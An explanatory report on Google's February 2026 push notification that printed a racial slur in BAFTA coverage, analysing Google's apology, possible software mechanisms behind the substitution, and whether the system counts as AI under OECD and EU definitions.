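# Google's apology for a BAFTA news notification containing a racial slur (February 2026)

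## The awards ceremony, the notification and the apology

On Monday 23 February 2026, Google sent some users of its phone app a notification about the British film awards that contained the N-word in full. The notification linked to a news article, and a line under the article's headline invited users to "see more on" the slur. Google apologised the next day and blamed its safety filters, the automatic checks meant to stop offensive text from reaching users. It also denied that AI was involved, contrary to some early news reports. In its explanation of only a few sentences, Google did not specify what kind of system produced the line or who was accountable for it.

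### The ceremony

The British Academy of Film and Television Arts (BAFTA) presents film awards that are roughly Britain's equivalent of the Oscars. It held the 79th ceremony on Sunday 22 February at the Royal Festival Hall in London. The guests included John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette syndrome, a neurodevelopmental disorder that causes involuntary movements and sounds called tics. Davidson, 54, is an executive producer of *I Swear*, a film about his life that won two awards that evening. According to CNN's *British film awards interrupted by racist slur from man with Tourette Syndrome* (2026), he had said before the ceremony that he was worried about his tics.

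In *Google apologizes after racial slur was seen in BAFTAs news alert*, Ardrey (2026) reported for USA Today that Davidson's condition includes coprolalia, the involuntary utterance of obscene or socially inappropriate words. The Tourette Association of America says in its *TAA Statement on the 2026 BAFTA Awards* (2026) that about 10% of people with tic disorders have coprolalia. It stresses that these tics do not reflect a person's beliefs, even though people often report uttering "the worst thing at the worst time".

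In a statement the day after the ceremony, BAFTA (2026) said it had told the audience, before and during the event, that Davidson was present and that they might hear strong language or involuntary noises. Early in the evening, Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo, two Black actors from the film *Sinners*, came on stage to present the award for visual effects, and Davidson shouted the N-word. The actors paused briefly and carried on. Davidson shouted other profanities that night. He later chose to leave the auditorium and watched the rest of the ceremony on a screen.

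The host, Alan Cumming, attributed the language to Davidson's condition and added, "We apologize if you were offended", as quoted in Michigan Public's *BAFTAs apologize after guest with Tourette syndrome uses racial slur during ceremony* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR. The "if" annoyed people, including Hannah Beachler, the production designer of *Sinners*, who called it a "throw away apology" in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for ‘Sinners’ News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026). She also wrote that the slur had been used three times that night, once directed at her.

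The BBC had time to cut the shouted slur before the broadcast. The ceremony began at 5 p.m. and the broadcast at 7 p.m., according to TheWrap's *BAFTA’s N-Word Debacle Was a Perfect Storm of Bad Hearing, Bad Decisions*. In between, editors trimmed the show to two hours, removing a winner's "Free Palestine" but leaving the slur in. The BBC said it had removed another racial slur and aired this one by mistake, according to TheWrap's *BAFTAs Broadcast Cut 2nd Racial Slur Before Including the Other ‘In Error’*. The version with the slur stayed on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, until Monday, when the BBC and BAFTA both apologised. BAFTA later commissioned an independent review. Davidson said in a statement that he was "deeply mortified if anyone considers my involuntary tics to be intentional".

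### The notification

By Monday morning, the shout was a large news story in Britain and the United States. Outlets such as CNN and NPR used the euphemism "the n-word" in their reports. Google later mentioned this euphemism when it explained what had gone wrong.

Google sent users a notification linking to "How the Tourette's Fallout Unfolded at the BAFTA Film Awards", an article in The Hollywood Reporter, an American film trade publication. Mediaite's *Google Apologizes for Sending Out AI-Generated Push Notification That Used the N-Word* dates the notification to Monday morning but gives no hour or time zone. Google disputes that the notification was AI-generated.

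A push notification is a short message that an app's operator sends to a phone without the user requesting it. It often appears on the lock screen, where anyone who can see the screen can read it without opening the app. The Google app is the company's search app for phones and includes Discover, a personalised feed of articles from around the web. Google explains on its help page for the feed that Discover can use a person's saved searches, browsing history and location, depending on their settings.

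The app's notifications work in a similar way. Google says on a separate help page that the app sends them about topics that might interest a user, such as TV shows, sports teams and "trending search topics", as well as weather updates and warnings of nearby crises. Users in the United States can follow a topic and receive notifications about it. Google may also choose topics based on a user's past searches, so someone could get an alert about the BAFTAs without asking for news of them. It is unclear whether the system that fills the Discover feed also picked this story, because Google mentioned only its "push notification systems" in its apology.

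A newspaper's notification normally announces the paper's own story, in words someone in the newsroom wrote or approved, to people who installed the paper's app. Google's alert pointed to another company's article and combined text from both companies. The Hollywood Reporter supplied the headline, which did not contain the slur, and Variety reported that Google added the line beneath it. A user glancing at a lock screen had little reason to notice where one company's text ended and the other's began.

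The words after "see more on" served as a label for the story's topic. In May 2024, 9to5Google (2024) described a new list of past notifications in a test version of the Google app. Tapping an alert in that list opened a search for a term associated with it. The label in the BAFTA alert may have been a search term of that kind, which would fit the invitation to "see more". But this is a guess based on an older version of the app, and Google did not mention search terms in its apology.

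Google's *Control notifications on Android* explains that users can stop notifications about a single topic, switch off a category such as weather or sports, or silence the Google app entirely in the phone's settings. Some alerts also have a "Not interested" button. These controls work by subject or category, and Google's help page for the app lists no setting for offensive wording. A user could reject the label in the BAFTA alert only after seeing it.

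### What the line said, and in which app

The public knows the wording mainly from screenshots, because Google deleted the notification from people's phones. Danny Price, an Instagram user, posted several of the best-known ones. *Google ‘deeply sorry’ after N-word written out in news alert* (Pierre, 2026), published in Entertainment Weekly, quotes his caption: "What an interesting Black History month this has turned out to be." (Black History Month falls in February in the United States.) Futurism credits the post with making the error go viral.

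Reports differ on the notification's wording. Pierre, Variety and TheWrap give "see more on" followed by the N-word, apparently in the singular. The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word*, citing screenshots that circulated on X, gives "See more about" followed by the plural. Futurism gives "see more on" followed by the plural.

The notification probably used the slur in the plural. Journalists who replace the whole word with "the N-word" can easily drop its ending, but The Daily Beast and Futurism masked only some of the letters, and both kept a final "s", which they are unlikely to have added by accident. Most outlets give the wording as "on" rather than "about", as does The Daily Beast in the line under its headline.

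The plural "s" in the label matters because mentioning a word, which means talking about the word itself, is different from using it to say something. News reports on the ceremony mentioned the slur because the story was about the word. A singular label could just about pass as a mention too, as a crude way of naming what Davidson had shouted. The plural reads as a name for a group of people, so the label becomes an offer of more stories about Black people, with the slur used to refer to them.

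The alert seems to have come from the Google app. Google referred to "Google app users" in its statement, and as the sender it should know which app it used. NDTV's *Google "Deeply Sorry" After Notification For BAFTA Uses N-Word* (2026) causes some confusion by mentioning Google News and its popularity in the United States, which suggests that the alert came from there. Google News is a separate product with its own apps, according to Google's guide to the places where it shows news.

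### The apology

On Tuesday 24 February, a Google spokesperson told the film trade outlet Deadline, "We're very sorry for this mistake." Google gave TheWrap and USA Today the same sentence, but told Entertainment Weekly and Variety that it was "deeply sorry". It added, in identical words in both versions, that it had removed the notification and was working to prevent a repeat.

Pierre's report, published early that afternoon New York time, has the fullest text of Google's apology. Google said that the mistake "shouldn't have happened" and promised "improved guardrails" for its notification systems. It said the systems had recognised a euphemism and replaced it with the offensive term, and repeated that AI was not involved. In the passages that news outlets quoted, Google apologised for the mistake without addressing anyone in particular, whereas BAFTA had apologised to Jordan and Lindo by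 name a day earlier.

Google said only that the alert went to "a very small subset of Google app users who get push notifications", without giving the number of recipients or the size of the larger group. TheWrap, citing Forbes, reported that the exact number of recipients was unknown. NDTV's paraphrase, that a "small number of users" received it, goes further than Google's statement, because a very small share of a very large group can still be a lot of people. An essay in Northend Agents, a community newspaper in Hartford, Connecticut, made this objection by asking whether readers should shrug the alert off if it had reached 1 million people instead of 10 million. Those figures are illustrative, and the coverage does not contain enough information to estimate the real number.

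Google said that it "caught the mistake quickly" and "immediately" removed the alert from devices, but it did not say when it sent the alert, when it removed it, or whether staff noticed the problem before screenshots began to circulate. The removal kept more people from finding the message on their phones, but others had already read it.

Reactions were mostly angry. Price used an expletive to describe the alert, and Futurism described heated arguments online. Much of the anger that week was directed at the BBC and BAFTA, and one BAFTA judge, Jonte Richardson, resigned over the handling of the ceremony. The Hollywood Reporter, whose headline had appeared directly above the slur, does not seem to have commented on the alert. The essay in Northend Agents criticized the wording of Google's apology, particularly the phrase "accidentally applied". It argued that if the automation involved was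 not AI, then people had engineered it, and asked whether anyone would lose their job over it.

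## Google's explanation: a euphemism turned into the slur

Google told Ardrey that the software behind its alerts, which is meant to describe web pages correctly, had "recognized a euphemism for an offensive term" on a number of pages and mistakenly put the term itself into the alert. It gave the same account to Deadline, which had initially reported that the alert was AI-generated and then added a clarification. According to The Daily Beast, Google also told Deadline: "Our safety filters did not properly trigger, which is what caused this."

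Google's account explains why the alert spelled the word out when news outlets were writing "the n-word". If Google's software was processing pages that used the euphemism, some later step must have turned it back into the slur. The alert's layout also fits this account, because a program can produce "see more on" and a label by filling in a template. The account is specific enough that anyone with access to Google's logs could disprove it if it were false, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

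Google has not identified the component that replaced the euphemism with the slur. Its remark about filters doesn't explain the replacement, because a filter that fails to trigger can let a slur through but can't put one into the text. By Google's own account there were two faults, the replacement and the filter failure, but it named only the filter failure as the cause.

In the BBC's paraphrase of the explanation, the system had recognised the slur itself. Variety's *Google ‘Deeply Sorry’ for BAFTA News Alert That Included N-Word* and Landymore's *Google Apologizes for Sending the Worst Push Notification You Can Possibly Imagine* both quote the sentence with the euphemism in it, and direct quotation is better evidence than paraphrase. The two versions describe different faults. If the software found the slur on web pages, it may have copied a word that a publisher or a commenter had printed.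 If it found only "the N-word", the slur came from Google's own data or software. Every page could then have been free of the slur, and checking the incoming pages for offensive language would have caught nothing. Google's wording doesn't rule out a mixture, since a few pages may have printed the word in full alongside the euphemism.

Google referred to "systems", and The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage* (2026) attributes the alert to an automated notification system. Nothing in the coverage suggests that an employee typed the label.

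### How software could turn a set of articles into a label

Google has not disclosed the design of these systems, so the sequence below is reconstructed from the apology, Google's help pages and blog posts, and published methods for labelling text. The real system may differ at any step. None of the steps below requires generative AI (a model that composes new text).

1. The software collects pages about the same event. Google's phrase "several web pages" implies that it drew on more than The Hollywood Reporter's article.
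2. It picks out expressions that recur in those pages and are rare elsewhere.
3. It links each expression to an entry in a database of concepts.
4. It fetches the standard name of the highest-scoring concept.
5. It puts that name into a fixed phrase, "see more on ...".
6. A safety filter checks the finished text.
7. Google's servers send the notification to phones.

Computer scientists call the linking step entity linking. Given the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", a program has to connect "Paris" to the city and not to Paris Hilton. It typically finds the expressions, lists candidate entries for each, and chooses among them. Cucerzan published one of the first such systems in 2007. Rao and colleagues later proposed a method that gathers candidates by comparing strings, acronyms and known aliases, then ranks them with a support vector machine, a type of classifier trained on examples.

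The known aliases come from an alias table, a stored list that links different expressions to one concept and gives the concept a standard name, so that a program can treat "New York", "NY" and "Big Apple" as the same city. Looking up an alias is mechanical, but choosing between candidates often involves a trained model, so it can be unclear whether even this fairly old-fashioned technique counts as AI.

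Google has a very large database of concepts called the Knowledge Graph. When introducing it, Google (2012) gave the example of "Taj Mahal", which can mean the monument or the musician, and said the database was tuned to what people search for and what Google finds on the web. Some of the data came from Freebase, a publicly editable database that Google acquired in 2010. *OK Google, What Is Your Ontology?* (2018) reconstructs Freebase's structure from a public copy containing 1.9 billion statements. Every object in Freebase has a unique code, "/m/" followed by a string of letters and digits, and the object's name is a separate piece of text attached to that code. So a program that has identified a concept has only a code, and must fetch some stored text before it can show a user anything.

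Codes of this form still seem to be in use in the Google app. Yesilyurt, a search researcher, decompiled the app, converting its program files back into a form people can read. *Google Discover Architecture* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes the first stage of the Discover feed as assigning Knowledge Graph codes to an article's topics. It also lists a type of card whose name suggests that Discover can group related articles. This evidence is at most suggestive, because Yesilyurt inferred much of it from component names, could not see the software on Google's servers, and was writing more about the Discover feed than about notifications. The one push channel that the analysis describes in detail accepts only sports scores and investment summaries, so the BAFTA alert presumably went through another channel.

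There is better evidence that "See more on" is a fixed phrase. On its Discover help page, Google tells users they can tap "Not interested in [Topic]" or "Don't show content from [Source]". The brackets are Google's own and mark blanks that the software fills in. "See more on" looks like the same kind of phrase.

### A worked example

Suppose that the software has collected 20 articles about the ceremony. It wants a label that is common in these articles and uncommon in general, because "film" would fit thousands of other stories. One simple way to score an expression is to multiply the share of the 20 articles that contain it by a measure of its rarity. If one ordinary page in *n* contains the expression, the rarity is the natural logarithm of *n*:

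score = share of the articles × ln(*n*)

This is a version of a standard weighting method called tf-idf. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Expression | Articles containing it | Ordinary pages containing it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-word | 18 of 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.90 × 8.52 = 7.7 |
| Tourette's | 19 of 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.95 × 7.60 = 7.2 |
| BAFTA | 20 of 20 | 1 in 500 | 1.00 × 6.21 = 6.2 |
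| film | 20 of 20 | 1 in 10 | 1.00 × 2.30 = 2.3 |

"N-word" scores highest, even though it appears in fewer of the articles than the other three expressions. Slightly different counts would have given "Tourette's" the top score, and the alert would have been harmless. The score measures only how distinctive an expression is, not how suitable it is as a label.

Next, the software looks up the winner in an alias table, also invented:

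| Entry | Standard name | Aliases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | British Academy Film Awards | BAFTA, BAFTAs, BAFTA Film Awards |
| T2 | Tourette syndrome | Tourette's, TS |
| T3 | the slur, written out | N-word, the N-word |

"N-word" is an alias in entry T3. The software takes the standard name from that entry and adds it to the "see more on" line, which then contains a word that may not have appeared in any of the 20 articles.

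The same replacement improves the labels in the other rows. For example, "Tourette's" would become "Tourette syndrome", which is more formal and easier to search for. An alias table is meant to replace casual or abbreviated expressions with full ones, and this goes badly wrong only when people use the alias to avoid the full expression. A table that stores both kinds of alias in the same column doesn't show which kind each one is.

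The error can happen even when the software identifies the topic correctly. "The N-Word" is also the title of a 2004 documentary, and "n-word" is a technical term in Danish grammar, but a good linking program would rule out both and identify the slur as the articles' subject. The table could also have been compiled carefully, since an encyclopedia may well title its article on the slur with the word itself and redirect readers there from the euphemism. The mistake is to display a name used to organise a database on someone's lock screen. Adding a second column of names that are safe to display would avoid it.

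Freebase had rules to prevent some embarrassing errors. *OK Google, What Is Your Ontology?* describes one that barred an entry from belonging to two incompatible kinds, which kept the 1984 film *The Terminator* separate from the Terminator film series. The rule was meant to keep false statements out of the information boxes beside Google's search results. A rule like this would not catch entry T3, because nothing in the entry is false.

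One objection to this reconstruction is that journalists wrote "the N-word" long before February 2026, so a table like this one should have produced the same label many times. Perhaps it did, and a filter removed it each time. That would explain Google's odd remark that the filters caused the error, since the substitution would have been routine and only the missed check that Monday would have been new. Alternatively, the feature or the table entry may have been new, or the system may never have ranked that expression highest for earlier stories about the slur.

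### Where the slur could have come from

The invented table produces the slur in the singular because dictionaries and encyclopedias list words that way. The real label was probably plural, judging by the masked spellings in The Daily Beast and Landymore's article. This difference is the best public clue to the mechanism, for which there are at least three candidates: an alias table or knowledge graph, a store of search queries, and a trained model that matches expressions by meaning.

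Google's public descriptions of its notifications give some support to the Knowledge Graph explanation. 9to5Google's *Google Search app getting ‘Notifications’ tab for followed topics on iOS* reports that the bell users tap for alerts appears on the information boxes for sports teams, TV shows and films. Those boxes draw on the Knowledge Graph. The article also quotes Google as saying that notifications exist only for some trending topics, "like people, places, or things". A table lookup also closely matches the sequence in Google's statement, from recognising a euphemism to applying the term it stands for.

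This theory doesn't easily explain the plural. An entry about the word would probably have a singular name. An entry about the people it insults would have a name such as "Black people", and the slur might be among the aliases. That table would turn the slur into the neutral term, the reverse of what happened. To produce the plural slur, someone or something must have stored it as a standard name. That would be strange, but strange records do get into databases that software compiles. In *Helping you along your Search journeys*, Fox (2018), then a Google vice president, announced an addition to the Knowledge Graph called the Topic Layer, which Google builds by analysing the web's content on a topic. Fox wrote that it develops "hundreds and thousands of subtopics", and staff are unlikely to have chosen all those names by hand.

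The plural is easier to explain if the label came from search queries. A search engine could link "N-word" to the slur, without an entry for the concept, so that a search for one also finds pages containing the other. It also has records of what people type, including plurals, misspellings and insults. If the software used the most common query linked to the euphemism as the label, nobody would have had to enter the plural slur in a database as the name of a topic.

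Several features of the app suggest that it uses search queries. Google's help page about notifications mentions "trending search topics". *Follow a topic on Search & Discover*, another Google page, explains that users can scroll to the end of their search results and tap "Follow this search". 9to5Google reported in March 2024 that at least some alerts also had a search attached. Yesilyurt's code analysis found separate labels for personalisation based on Knowledge Graph codes and on queries, which suggests that the app uses both.

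Google's own wording counts against the query theory. The company said its systems recognised a euphemism on web pages, and it did not mention searches. The theory requires an extra step linking the expression on a page to something users typed. Google may have left that step out of a short press statement, but the statement contains no hint of it.

The remaining candidate is a model that has learned from large amounts of text which expressions have similar meanings. It represents each expression as a list of numbers, and expressions that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. It might give "N-word" a similarity of 0.85 to the plural slur, 0.83 to the singular and 0.79 to "racial slur" (invented numbers again). Software that takes the closest match would then print the plural because of a difference of 0.02. This model chooses from existing expressions instead of writing new text, so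 it isn't generative AI, although many people would call it AI of some kind.

Google uses machine learning to divide topics into subtopics. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Confirmed Launching Subtopics Ranking In Mid-November 2020* describes a change to Search that finds subtopics of a broad query. For "home exercise equipment", these included budget equipment and ideas for small spaces. The change affected the range of search results, not the text of notifications, so it shows only that Google used a related technique years before the alert. A trained model's involvement would fit badly with Google's flat statement that the error "did not involve AI", unless the company meant only generative AI.

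Search queries explain the plural best of the three, though only slightly. A model matching by meaning could produce it just as easily, but would make Google's denial harder to defend. An alias table fits Google's description best but is the weakest explanation for the plural. A combination may be more likely than any one alone. The software could have used a table to link the euphemism to a concept, then displayed the concept under its most popular search term. Copying from a web page could also explain a plural, but it contradicts Google's account. If the masked spellings were wrong and the label was singular, the alias table would become the simplest explanation.

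### The name of a word and a name for people

Whichever mechanism was at work, it erased the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Writers can mark a mention with quotation marks, or use a euphemism such as "the N-word" to mention the word without printing it. The euphemism refers to the word itself, whereas the slur is a degrading name for people.

The articles about the ceremony concerned a word that Davidson had shouted. If an editor had replaced "the N-word" with the slur in the sentence "Davidson shouted the N-word", many readers would have objected, but the verb "shouted" would still have made clear that the sentence was reporting what Davidson said. The phrase "See more on" is normally followed by a subject, such as film awards or Tourette syndrome, and Google's template put no quotation marks around the blank. The slur therefore appeared as Google's name for the subject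 rather than as something Davidson had said.

Databases of concepts are prone to this confusion when the concept is itself a word. Entry T3 in the invented table is about a word and has that word as its standard name, so the stored text is the same whether a program uses it to discuss the slur or to call people by it. The database could record separately that the entry is about a word. Freebase gave its entries types, such as "person" or "film", and a type for words would let a template print "the word" before the name or refuse to print it. A notification that said "see more on the word", followed by the slur in full, would still have been bad, but it would have described the articles correctly, which is what Google said the systems were for.

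The plural suggests that the confusion came before the template, in a program that treated "the N-word," which names a word, as equivalent to the plural slur, which refers to a group of people. An alias table with a singular name for the word would not have equated the two. A list of related searches easily could, because a typed query usually doesn't show whether the person wanted to read about the slur or was using it.

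### What Google would have to disclose

Google has sometimes explained similar errors in more detail. In May 2015, offensive search terms brought up unexpected places on Google Maps. Google (2015) explained that Maps uses content about places from across the web, and that people had typically used the offensive terms in online discussions of those places. In 2026, Google described the start and end of the process behind the error, but not how the slur was introduced.

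To confirm its account, the company would not need to publish the whole design of its notification systems. A few records from 23 February would settle most of it:

- The stored label, with its source. This would show whether the word was plural and whether the software took it from a concept's name, a search query or a list of similar expressions.
- The web pages that the software processed. If none of them contained the slur in full, Google's version is right and the BBC's paraphrase is wrong.
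- The link between the euphemism and the slur, including its date and whether a person, a fixed rule or a trained model created it. Google would also have to explain what it means by "AI", since a trained model may have made the link without generating any text.
- The filter's log for this alert. "Did not properly trigger" could mean that the filter never checked the finished line, or that it checked the line and passed it.

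Google could also rerun that day's version of the software on the same pages, with the filter switched off. If it produced the slur again, and the records contained a stored link from "N-word" to the slur, outsiders would have good reason to accept the explanation. Google promised "improved guardrails" and may have changed the system since then, so the test is possible only if it kept the old version and the data.

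## The case that AI was involved

Deadline's first report on the apology called the notification AI-generated. Engadget and Mediaite repeated the claim, which also appears in the OECD's register of AI incidents. Deadline withdrew it after hearing from Google, but some people did not believe Google's denial. They had reason to be suspicious, because in the previous months Google had added AI-written headlines to Discover and sent notifications that opened an AI chatbot.

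There is little evidence that generative AI wrote the line containing the slur. Other kinds of AI are much harder to rule out, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI.

### How one unsourced claim spread

The opening sentence of Deadline's revised story, as reproduced by the celebrity gossip blog Celebitchy, calls the alert "computer-generated". Deadline gave no source for its original wording, and the first Google statement it quoted was a short apology that didn't mention AI. The story also compared the alert with Apple's AI news alerts, which Apple had withdrawn after a series of errors, so the reporter may have assumed that Google's alerts worked the same way.

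Deadline was a little too confident when it added a clarification that Google had "made clear" that the alert was not AI-generated. Landymore wrote more carefully that "Google claims" this, and TheWrap attributed the denial to the company. Deadline's clarification was better than its original unsourced claim, but the source was the company responsible for the error.

Not every outlet that had relied on the first version carried the correction. Engadget's *Google sent an AI-generated push alert that included a racial slur* (2026) credits Deadline for the claim, and a copy of the page from August 2026 still had no correction. Mediaite quoted Deadline's story and had not corrected its own headline by 25 February, though it may have done so later. Neither outlet offered evidence beyond Deadline's one unsupported sentence.

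The people who rejected Google's denial did not have inside information either. Celebitchy quoted the clarification in full and was still "willing to bet" that the error was partly or completely due to AI. One commenter there called it "100% AI", and another dismissed Google's explanation, along with BAFTA's and the BBC's, as a "lame excuse". A third compared the software to Davidson, saying it had picked up the word only because other people use it deliberately to hurt. That is a fair point about a language model, but it applies equally to a log of search queries.

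Landymore instead reported the denial and argued that criticism of AI in the news was justified anyway. He may well be right about the industry, but his argument is not evidence of what produced this alert.

### What Google was already doing with AI

In mid-2025, Google began adding AI-written summaries to Discover. According to Engadget's *Google adds AI-generated summaries to Discover*, the US launch focused on popular lifestyle topics such as sports and entertainment. Each summary drew on several publishers' articles, and users could tap "see more" to expand it and see the articles.

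AI-written headlines followed later that year. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) repeated examples The Verge had found. A PC Gamer story about *Baldur's Gate 3* players building an army of unkillable children appeared as "BG3 players exploit children". An Ars Technica story that gave no price for a new gaming machine became "Steam Machine price revealed". Google told The Verge that this was "a small UI experiment".

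By 23 January 2026, a month before the BAFTA alert, Google had made the experiment a permanent feature. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* quotes Google as saying that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". Google insisted that the AI was not rewriting any publisher's headline, because each new headline "reflects information across a range of sites".

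Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that when several outlets cover a story, Google's AI combines the details and writes a single headline for what Google calls a "trending topic". The card shows up to three publishers' icons and text such as "Android Authority +11". Tapping the headline opens an AI summary, but tapping the picture opens the first outlet's article. Many users would therefore blame that outlet for a headline it had never seen.

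Google's AI headlines could be badly wrong. Hollister (2026), in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, described a Discover card headed "US reverses foreign drone ban" that linked to a PCMag article specifically saying this had not happened.

Google was using AI in notifications too. In October, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sending Push Notifications That Go To AI Mode Searches* (2025) described Google app alerts that opened AI Mode, a version of Google's search that answers questions with AI-written text. Glenn Gabe, who had received several, said they were about "a newsy topic" and carried the AI Mode icon. In December, the same site's *Google Discover Notifications That Go AI Mode Responses* (2025) criticised such alerts for looking like links to news articles. Jetstream's *How to Check Google’s AI Mode Content Notifications on Android*, from a small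 blog that follows the feature in Japan, reports that users received them if they had "News and stories" notifications switched on. It adds that the app had previously sent notifications with AI-summarised content.

The closest precedent came from Hollister, who had seen some of the "trending topics" headlines as push notifications on his phone a month before the BAFTA alert. Tapping them opened a chatbot that ran on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and tried to summarise the news.

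### How well the alert fits the pattern

The BAFTA alert had a few things in common with these features. It concerned an entertainment story that many outlets were covering, and Google said its systems had found the euphemism on several pages. The words "see more" also match the button on the AI summaries, but they are so common in apps that the match is very weak evidence.

The differences matter more. The alert displayed The Hollywood Reporter's own headline and linked to its article. Google's AI notifications, as users described them, opened AI Mode or a Gemini chatbot, and the ones Hollister saw carried headlines that Google's AI had written. None of the coverage of the BAFTA alert mentions an AI Mode icon. Google seems to have added only a stock phrase followed by a topic label, which leaves very little text for a language model to have written.

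The slur itself also makes it less likely that a language model wrote the wording. Companies train chatbots such as Gemini to avoid slurs, so a model naming the story's topic would more likely have produced something like "BAFTA controversy". Such training can fail, but a program that copies stored text could reproduce a slur without any such failure.

The best argument for the sceptics comes from Google's earlier statements. When The Verge asked about the AI headlines in December, Google described a design that "changes the placement of existing headlines" and didn't mention AI, even though AI was writing the headlines people were complaining about. This gave readers reason to read the company's February statement closely. Google also had a motive to keep AI out of the story, because it had just made the disputed headlines permanent.

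However, Google's December statement was evasive, while its February statement flatly denied that AI was involved. In January Google had openly called the Discover feature "AI-powered". A false denial is also riskier than leaving AI out of a statement, because engineers inside the company would know it was false. Given this background, AI involvement was a reasonable guess on Monday, but the background does little to support that guess after Tuesday's denial. The alert's format also suggests that it didn't come from the AI features users had described.

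### The entry in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public register compiled from news reports. Its entry, *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology*, calls the alert "AI-generated" and lists the system's task as "content generation". It classes the event as an AI incident on the grounds that an AI system helped to generate the alert and that the offensive content harmed communities. Both the summary and this reasoning end with the tag "[AI generated]", so a language model wrote the register's finding that AI was to blame.

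The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how software makes such entries. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events it has tagged with concepts such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events.

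The same models then classify each article about the event separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, based on three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rankings in their own countries. The monitor keeps at most a few dozen of about 1,000 events a day.

This process is poorly suited to catching an error like Deadline's. Taking the most common label works well when articles are independent, because most won't repeat one reporter's mistake, but when outlets copy each other, each copy makes the mistaken label more likely to be chosen. The first step may even favour disputed cases, since Event Registry might tag an article as mentioning AI even if it reports that Google denied using it.

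The monitor's timing made the problem worse, because it handles events one to four days after they happen and writes each summary when it adds the entry. It probably processed the BAFTA alert before the end of February, when the available coverage included uncorrected stories from Engadget and Mediaite. A later correction by either outlet would not automatically change the summary.

The OECD says that it does not independently verify the information in the monitor and that entries do not represent its official views. The entry carries the name of a respected organisation, but it only records what some news outlets reported, so it adds no evidence that AI was involved.

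The AI Incident Database, a separate register of "harms or near harms" from AI systems, relies more on human editors. It does not appear to list the alert. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reviewed the 109 entries added between February and April but did not discuss the alert. It does not seem to be among the 148 entries in his roundup for May to July either. However, the first roundup describes only some of its entries in detail, and the database often adds events long after they happen.

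If the alert is missing from the database, a strict definition of AI is probably not the reason. The database has entries on a delivery van that got stuck on tidal flats after following GPS directions and a Google earthquake warning system that underestimated a 2023 earthquake in Turkey, so an automated notification containing a slur would also fit.

### What counts as AI

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, recommendations, predictions and content. The main requirement is inference. A system does not have to write text or keep learning after its release to qualify.

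Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act uses almost the same words. In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on interpreting them, which are not legally binding but help with borderline cases. The Commission distinguishes AI from ordinary software by its ability to infer. It counts machine learning as AI, along with some older systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. It excludes basic data processing, in which a program follows fixed instructions, and simple prediction systems that use elementary statistics such as an average. The Act's definition is a useful test whether or not its rules would cover an alert like this one.

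Google uses the term "AI" broadly. Its guide to the systems that rank search results applies the term to RankBrain, introduced in 2015, which helps Google understand how words relate to concepts, and to neural matching, which matches the concepts in a query to those in a page. Neither is a chatbot, and both do something close to connecting an expression to what it stands for, which is the step Google says went wrong in February. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in January* (2026), published less than three weeks before the alert, dates the company's investment in "machine learning and AI" back more than 20 years, long before generative AI became a consumer product.

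Google's press office sometimes distinguishes AI from other automation differently. *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) quotes Google on an experiment in which a large language model rewrote headlines in search results. Google said that it had used "automated systems" to generate titles "for many years" and that the experiment had a similar aim. Those older systems may well have included machine learning. A spokesperson used to this vocabulary might say "AI" when a language model is involved and "automated systems" for everything else.

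The table applies these definitions to the three mechanisms that could have turned the euphemism into the slur.

| Mechanism | OECD definition | EU AI Act, with the guidelines | Google's published usage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alias table: the program looks up "N-word" and prints the entry's standard name | Probably not AI, because a lookup infers nothing | Not AI if people wrote the rules, since this is basic data processing | Probably not AI |
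| Search queries: the program prints the most common query linked to the euphemism | Unclear, because counting is barely inference | Probably not AI if it only counts; AI if a trained model made the link | AI if a system like RankBrain made the link |
| Trained model: the program prints the expression closest in meaning | AI | AI | AI |

The definitions agree that a trained model is AI, so if one chose the slur as the closest match for "N-word", Google's denial was wrong by the standards of the OECD, the EU and its own search guide. A plain lookup is almost as clearly not AI. The definitions are less clear about the use of search queries, which explains the plural in the label slightly better than the other two possibilities do.

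### The error and the system around it

The table covers only the replacement of the euphemism, but the software also had to select an article and choose who would receive the alert. Google may use people's past searches to choose recipients, and such personalisation usually relies on machine learning. The process as a whole therefore probably involved AI as the OECD defines it.

Google's denial is narrower than this. The company said "This system error did not involve AI", which doesn't rule out AI elsewhere in the system. If a trained model correctly identified the slur as the subject of the articles, and a simple lookup then fetched the wrong kind of name for it, the error would be in the lookup. Google's statement would then be true even though AI had helped to produce the alert.

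The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm "directly or indirectly", so the AI does not have to malfunction. If a recommendation model delivered the alert to people likely to be interested in it, the model's use contributed indirectly to whatever harm followed. The OECD's monitor could therefore be right to classify the event as an AI incident, even though its stated reason, that AI generated the content, is probably wrong.

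The event would also need to involve a kind of harm on the OECD's list, which covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The monitor listed the event under harm to communities. That seems reasonable for a racial slur sent to people's phones, although the OECD doesn't specify how serious such harm must be. But if the definition is read this loosely, many everyday failures of apps and websites would also be AI incidents, and readers would learn little from the label about what went wrong.

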